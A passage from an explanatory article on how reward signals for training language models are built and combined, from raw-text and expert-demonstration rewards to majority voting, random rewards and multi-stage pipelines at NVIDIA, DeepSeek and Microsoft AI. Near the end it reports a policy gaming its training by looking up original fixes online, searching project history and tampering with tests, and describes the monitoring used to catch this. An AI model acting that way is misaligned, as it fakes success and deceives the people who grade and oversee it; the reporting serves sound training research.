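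The method depends on wrong continuations that are hard to reject. The overall gain was only 1.0 point with 8 passages per batch instead of 32, and 0.8 when the team split passages only at the ends of sentences. Fan and colleagues think the second drop happened because keeping sentences whole meant discarding a lot of text, which left batches of unrelated passages. When they split anywhere, many wrong continuations came from the same web page as the right one. A noisier collection of web pages reduced the gain from 7.7 points to 5.3. Without a small penalty on large scores, the gain was 6.4 points, and best-of-n on school mathematics got worse as n grew, eventually falling below picking a solution at random.

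The team also used the Qwen-based reward model to train two Llama policies with GRPO. The table gives each run's best test accuracy.

| Reward | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
| Same reward model, scoring layer untrained | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Reward model trained on raw text | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
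| Skywork, 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |

The raw-text reward model beat at least one Skywork model in three of the four columns, although the Skywork models were stronger in most of the best-of-n tests. Surprisingly, the reward model in the second row, whose scoring layer still had its random starting weights, produced 13.1 points of the smaller policy's 15.2-point gain on MATH. Most of that gain therefore didn't come from anything the reward model had learned from the text.

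A reward model trained on raw text also learns which texts belong together, which is different from learning which are good. Suppose the practice paired old letters with their summaries and used other letters' summaries as the rejected ones. The model would learn to spot a summary of the wrong letter, but it would learn little that helps it score "dizzy since starting the new tablets" above the mistaken "dizzy since stopping the new tablets".

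Learning a reward from raw text saves money mainly when it replaces human labels. Fan and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could label the roughly 849,000 pairs in ten public datasets for about $2,000. Raw text may be more useful as preparation for training on preference data. Ordinary preference data raised the base Llama model's RewardBench 2 score by 6.5 points, and by 10.4 points when the model had trained on raw text first. The instruction-tuned version of the same model gained 13.1 points without the raw-text training.

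### Learning from experts' examples

Summaries that doctors wrote themselves contain more information about quality. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that scores these summaries above the policy's, rather than training the policy to copy them. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists privacy as one reason to avoid collecting preference labels, and privacy matters for patients' letters.

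*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trains a small classifier to tell experts' responses from the policy's. The method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward is ln D, where D is the classifier's estimated probability that an expert wrote the response. This gives −0.22 for D = 0.8 and −1.61 for D = 0.2. The policy's responses soon lose the features that first distinguished them from the experts', so the team keeps retraining the classifier on recent responses.

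PARED was tested on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to answer questions for either adults or children. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original, excluding ties, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Copying, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
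| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

PARED was most useful after copying, or when there were few examples. The gap between PARED and DPO is within the margins of error.

This isn't a clean test of learning from people, because GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations and another language model supplied the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The demonstrations did contribute something beyond those scores. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the copying model on the two scores directly, its win rate fell from 79.0% to 73.8%. But the classifier rewards resemblance, and its only input is eight numbers, so a summary with the wrong date could be indistinguishable from a doctor's.

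A critic that reads the full text is more likely to notice the date. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), the critic compares the policy's answer with an expert's answer to the same question. An earlier version judged one answer at a time, and training became unstable because, once the policy wrote as well as the experts, the critic could only guess. Letting the critic declare a tie was crucial. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) infers a reward for the reasoning process from experts' written reasoning.

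### What users do next

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on people's reactions in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model classified each user's next message into one of five levels, from rejecting the response to being clearly satisfied. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The team counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval, discarded the unclear cases, and kept 186,000 rated responses.

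Without the unclear level, the ratings run from 1 to 4. The reward model predicts the probability that a rating is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Training uses one scale for all prompts, so these scores are easier to compare across letters than Bradley–Terry scores.

The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On the original RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best. Peng and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version to choose DPO pairs from fresh responses by Llama 3.1 8B, which raised Llama's average on six tests from 58.1 to 62.6. Choosing the pairs with ArmoRM, a conventional reward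 model, raised it to 60.4.

WildReward needs no paid labellers, but it still relies on human feedback, because a language model interprets users' reactions to the responses they read. This feedback has human faults, such as users complaining when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. The team found and corrected only 572 such complaints, but without that correction, the 4-billion-parameter version preferred the proper refusal 28.5% of the time instead of 90.4%.

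Doctors may correct a summary, open the full letter or change the letter's urgency. The practice could record these actions, but only for a model it already uses. The record also wouldn't show any fault the doctor missed. If a summary leaves out a patient's fall and the doctor never opens the letter, the summary looks the same in the record as a good one.

### Rewarding agreement and confidence

A model can also supply its own reward without grading its answers the way a self-rewarding model does. Suppose the policy answers the question about the appointment eight times, giving "14th" five times, "3rd" twice and "20th" once. Majority voting gives each "14th" a reward of 1 and the other answers 0. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy trains this way on the unlabelled test questions. Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 competition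 from 12.9% to 40.2%.

The gains come from sharpening, which raises the probability of the answers the policy already gives most often. In the table, the policy starts with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for the three dates. Each round applies the tilted-policy formula with β = 1 to the previous round's policy.

| Round | "14th" | "3rd" | "20th" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
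| 2 | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

These numbers are the same whichever date is right. If the correct date is the 14th, accuracy rises from 60% to 97%, but if it is the 3rd, accuracy falls from 30% to 2%. So voting raises accuracy on questions where the most common answer is right and lowers it on the rest.

According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority answers in one study were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were right, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority and so correctly earned 0. Even so, when the majority is wrong, GRPO makes only wrong responses more likely.

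Voting doesn't work directly on summaries because two are rarely identical. A confidence reward avoids this by scoring a response higher when the model had few plausible alternatives for each token. But the model can assign high probability to a generic summary such as "The patient has written about her health", and it could write that for every letter. Every response in a group would then earn about the same reward, leaving no useful differences for GRPO to correct the model with.

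Long training runs tend to collapse. In one large study that Gupta and Joshi review, every reward based on the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse, by about step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Average accuracy can fail to reveal the damage. Across three models in another study, it stayed flat or rose even though voting made 21.6% of problems unsolvable and only 0.7% newly solvable. Labeling a fifth of the problems prevented collapse in one experiment, but only when the researchers chose the problems carefully instead of at random.

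### When a coin toss improves mathematics

Some of these gains may have little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same kind of mathematics problems in each run, but varied what earned a reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| A response earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
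| its answer is right | 29.1 |
| it matches the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random provides no information about mathematics, but it produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. On Llama and OLMo models, the random and wrong rewards mostly left scores flat or lowered them. Likewise, TTRL worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on the others.

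Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a skill Qwen2.5-Math already had. The model often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. It was right 61% of the time when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Training with incorrect or random rewards increased the share of responses containing code from 65% to 90% or more. Making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

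Random rewards can favour an existing habit even though they push each response up as often as down. The team attributes this to the limit that GRPO, like PPO, puts on each update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12% before further pushes have no effect. A token at 90% never reaches the limit, because a fifth more would exceed 100%. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often. Without the limit, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though scores in single runs still rose or fell by chance.

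*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. It agrees that the limit makes the model's outputs more predictable, but finds that predictability alone doesn't improve them. It proposes instead that a model that is usually right produces few wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance.

Contaminated tests are a third explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen2.5-Math had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated calculations, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the faulty rewards switch Qwen models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit this, because wrong, random and format rewards changed scores by only −0.4 to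 +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 on synthetic problems with random rewards and got gains, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen. They compared a checkpoint from the end of the model's main training with one from soon after its developers had switched to more task-focused text, training both on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. So the result depends on what the model has already learned, not just on the quality of the responses.

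Individual runs varied very widely around the averages. The best of the later checkpoint's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Mao and colleagues could identify that run only because they had the right answers to the test problems.

### What a label-free method has to beat

Training with a label-free reward should therefore beat the same training with random rewards, over several runs and on more than one model family. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add a comparison that needs no further training, using the model before this training with a better prompt or a few worked examples. If that does as well, the training has probably taught the model little more than how to present its answers.

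Fan and colleagues' untrained scoring layer is a useful control of this kind, though its scores aren't quite random, because it gives the same response the same score every time and may by chance reward a helpful habit. Compared with this control, the reward model's training on raw text added 2.1 points on MATH for the smaller policy and 0.9 for the larger one. Without the control, the gains would appear to be 15.2 and 1.4 points.

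The practice could run the same check on a confidence reward. It would train one policy on that reward and another on rewards set by coin tosses, using the same letters and the same number of steps. Doctors would then compare 200 pairs of summaries without knowing which policy wrote which. This takes an extra training run and an afternoon or two of labelling, so the practice would still need some labels to show that the reward works, even though training on it needs none.

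## How do current training pipelines combine these signals?

The practice can combine several sources of reward. A program can check the dates in a summary, a judge can apply a rubric, and a reward model trained on the doctors' choices can score the rest. Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe mixtures of this kind. Plesner and colleagues point out that even with a perfect checker, a developer may also want to reward style, consistency or a suitable length.

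### 82,000 pairs and five stages of training

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters at NVIDIA. After supervised fine-tuning, the models went through five stages of reinforcement learning in this order: human preferences, following checkable instructions, mathematics, contest programming and repairing real software.

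The team trained the first-stage reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. About 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3, two public datasets with human labels. The team generated the remaining pairs, roughly 36,000, with language models.

In synthetic pairs, the better response often comes from the stronger model, so a reward model can identify it by its polished writing. Wang and colleagues therefore took the good responses from the weaker model and the bad responses from the stronger one.

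1. A language model rewrote a prompt so that it was slightly off topic.
2. The stronger model answered the rewritten prompt. This became the rejected response to the original prompt.
3. The weaker model's good response to the original prompt became the chosen one.

For the dizziness letter, the rewritten prompt might request a summary for the receptionist who books appointments. The stronger model's summary would be fluent and cover the 14th but omit the dizziness, while the weaker model's plainer summary would mention it. Directly asking the strong model for subtly wrong answers didn't work.

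The reward model had 72 billion parameters and used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Starting from a model already trained on 15 million preference pairs helped early on but gave a slightly lower final RewardBench score. The reward model's size mattered more than its starting point. A 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer answers, and policies trained with it scored about 3% lower on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition than policies trained with the 72-billion-parameter one.

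The preference stage reused prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts could make training collapse. The team also removed mathematics and contest programming prompts, which later stages could score more reliably. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

The table tracks the 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons before answering. ArenaHard tests how well a model answers general requests, IFEval tests whether it follows checkable instructions, LiveCodeBench tests contest programming, and SWE-bench Verified tests software repair.

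| After this stage | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| Human preferences | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
| Checkable instructions | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| Contest programming | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
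| Software repair | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

The preference stage raised the contest programming score by 10.6 points, more than the other four stages combined, even though it used no programming prompts. Wang and colleagues credit shorter, less repetitive reasoning, which leaves more room to finish a solution within the length limit. Much of this gain may therefore come from using the available tokens better, and a different first stage might have produced some of it.

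The same stage lowered the IFEval score by 20.8 points, partly because the qualities people like in an answer can conflict with strict instructions. The next stage raised the IFEval score above its earlier level but lowered the ArenaHard score, which never returned to its peak.

Separate stages also avoid delays. Comparing a mathematical answer with a key is almost instant, but running the tests for a batch of 1,024 programs took about seven minutes even after the team had sped it up. In a mixed batch, training on the mathematical answers would have to wait until the code tests finished.

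### A sum or a gate

A response can pass a check on its instructions and still be badly written. For the models that always reason, Wang and colleagues therefore combined the checker with their reward model:

reward = 1 + σ(s) if the response passes the check, and 0 if it fails

Here, s is the reward model's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The preference score counts only for responses that pass the check.

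The obvious alternative to the gate is a weighted sum of the two signals. For example, the practice's model might draft a reply to the patient confirming which appointment she wants to move. The checker tests whether the reply mentions the 14th, and the reward model gives higher scores to a warm tone. The table compares the gate with a sum in which both signals have a weight of 1, and shows the resulting GRPO advantages.

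| Draft | Check | s | Sum | Advantage | Gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right date, warm | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.34 | 1.73 | +1.28 |
| Right date, curt | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.45 | 1.27 | +0.68 |
| Wrong date, warm | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Wrong date, curt | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.98 |

Training with the sum makes the warm reply with the wrong date more likely and the curt but correct reply less likely. Training with the gate makes both correct replies more likely, especially the warm one.

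Giving the check a weight of 3 would fix the order in this group, just as heavier weights can within a rubric. But if all four drafts had the wrong date, the check would add nothing to any of them, and the warmest draft would still get the highest total reward. With the gate, all four would get a reward of 0, so GRPO would make no update. However, the gate also keeps the policy from learning about tone from prompts it always gets wrong, and if the check wrongly rejects a good draft, that draft loses its preference score too.

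Penalties need similar care. To stop the model from mixing languages in its reasoning, Wang and colleagues gave mixed responses a reward of −1 in the mathematics stage. The same penalty lowered performance in the programming stage, probably because some groups had no correct program. If seven wrong programs get 0 and an eighth response gets −1 for mixing languages, the seven are above average and each receives an advantage of +0.38. The team then gave mixed responses a reward of 0 instead, so a correct program still loses its reward if the response mixes languages, but wrong programs no longer get a positive advantage.

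Pipelines can also combine code-based checks with language model judges. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites VerIF, which uses both code and a language model to check whether instructions were followed. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) puts both kinds of test into one rubric, so a model can train on fully and partly checkable tasks in the same stage.

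Human preferences can also enter less directly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it for ranking a human-preferred report above a rejected one, using the right format, and scoring well with a judge. Only the first reward comes directly from human comparisons of reports.

### The order can change

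*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the successor to *Nemotron-Cascade*, starts with checkable instructions and trains on human preferences later. Instruction training still made general answers worse, but preference training now had a negligible effect on instruction following. It therefore made sense to train on instructions first, then use preference training to improve the general answers again.

The new preference stage used a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters, trained using HelpSteer3's method. The model compared every pair among 16 responses to each prompt, making 120 comparisons per prompt and 15,360 per training step of 128 prompts. The stage lasted about 30 steps, compared with about 800 before.

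Wang and colleagues suggested that a large generative reward model might reduce the conflict with strict instructions. The successor's result is consistent with that idea but doesn't isolate the reward model's effect, because the fine-tuning data, the length of the stage and the KL penalty also changed. If the practice copies either order, it should test its model after each stage.

### Training specialists and merging them

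A developer can also train a separate policy for each kind of task and then merge the policies. The usual method is on-policy distillation, the token-by-token training that Su and colleagues used to merge their specialist judges. If the merged model (the student) gives the token "starting" a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.8, the token's advantage is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or 0.47.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* merged three specialist models partway through training: one for mathematics, one trained on human preferences, and one trained on instructions and several other tasks. This raised the score on the hard prompts of a newer ArenaHard test from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while preference training alone reached 80.7 in 160 steps. On creative writing, both methods scored about 71. But the 52 steps don't include training the specialists, one of which had already gone through preference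 training.

DeepSeek (2026) merged more than ten specialist models to make its V4 models. At every position, the student model learned from the specialist's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just for the token the student had written. This takes more computing, but DeepSeek found that using a single token made the updates noisy and training often unstable.

DeepSeek used program checks and tests to reward easily checked tasks. For other tasks, it replaced scalar reward models with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself served as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning trained it to judge as well as write. DeepSeek says this needed only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations", but its description of the method doesn't give the number of annotations or any figures comparing the method with a scalar reward model. Like a self-rewarding model, the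 policy may overlook its own errors.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes three specialist models. The first, for science, mathematics and contest programming, trained on more than 5 million questions with answers and 160,000 programming problems. A program or a judge compared the model's answers with the reference answers, and tests scored its code. The second, for software and tool use, earned rewards from tests and checks on the final state of a database. AI feedback covered qualities that are harder to specify, such as whether the model had understood the task. The third covered helpfulness and safety.

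To build software repair tasks, Microsoft AI began with 102 million proposed code changes from GitHub. About 4.87 million passed the first filters, and only 265,617 became working tasks with reliable tests.

The policy still cheated by searching the internet for the original fix, looking for it in the project's saved history, and tampering with the tests. The team restricted internet access, deleted the later history, and restored the test files before grading. A language model also monitored the policy's attempts, and people reviewed the ones it flagged.

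The team also checked the answer keys. When the strongest model rarely matched a key, a judge compared the key with the model's most common answer, with the two unlabeled and in random order. If the judge preferred the model's answer, the team dropped the question.

The table shows where each developer used the different signals.

| Report | Programs and tests | Judges or rubrics | Human preferences |
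|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Instructions, mathematics, contest programming | Software repair, by similarity to a human fix | First stage, and as part of the gated reward |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Instructions, contest programming, software repair with tests | Long documents, software repair without tests | A later stage, and one of the three merged specialists |
| DeepSeek | Easily checked tasks | Tasks that are hard to check | A small, unstated number of annotations |
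| Microsoft AI | Mathematics, programming, software, tool use | Some answers, and conduct during longer tasks | Helpfulness and safety |

In *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, Microsoft AI says that human preference data shows whether better benchmark results also improve users' experience. The company hasn't published a full list of its datasets and data providers, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft strikes out on its own*.

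Some leading developers disclose much less. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, from the same publisher, lists the training data and methods for GPT-5.6 as undisclosed. OpenAI says only that it rewarded reasoning that led to successful output and that human trainers supplied some of the data. Readers therefore can't tell from the open reports how much the strongest closed models depend on human preferences.

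### Tuning a model for one customer

Customers can now buy some of this training as a service. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* describes Frontier Tuning, which uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to one organisation's work. The training examples are traces of real tasks, meaning the steps, decisions and actions an agent took to complete them. Training takes place in an environment that only the customer can access.

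A trace from the medical practice might contain the letter, the model's summary and what the doctor did next. It wouldn't show faults the doctor missed, so the practice would still need a grader (a checker, judge or reward model) to turn each new summary into a reward.

A gated grader would suit the letters. A program could first reject any summary that has more than two sentences or contains a date that isn't in the letter. A judge could then score the remaining summaries with the doctors' rubric, and a reward model trained on the doctors' choices could break ties. Before paying for training, the practice should run this grader on eight summaries of each of a few hundred letters to check that summaries of the same letter usually get different rewards.

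Only tests that rarely reject a good summary belong in the gate. A program that requires every medicine in the summary to appear in the letter will reject a correct summary if the patient writes "Norvasc" and the summary uses the drug's generic name, "amlodipine". The judge should handle that comparison instead.
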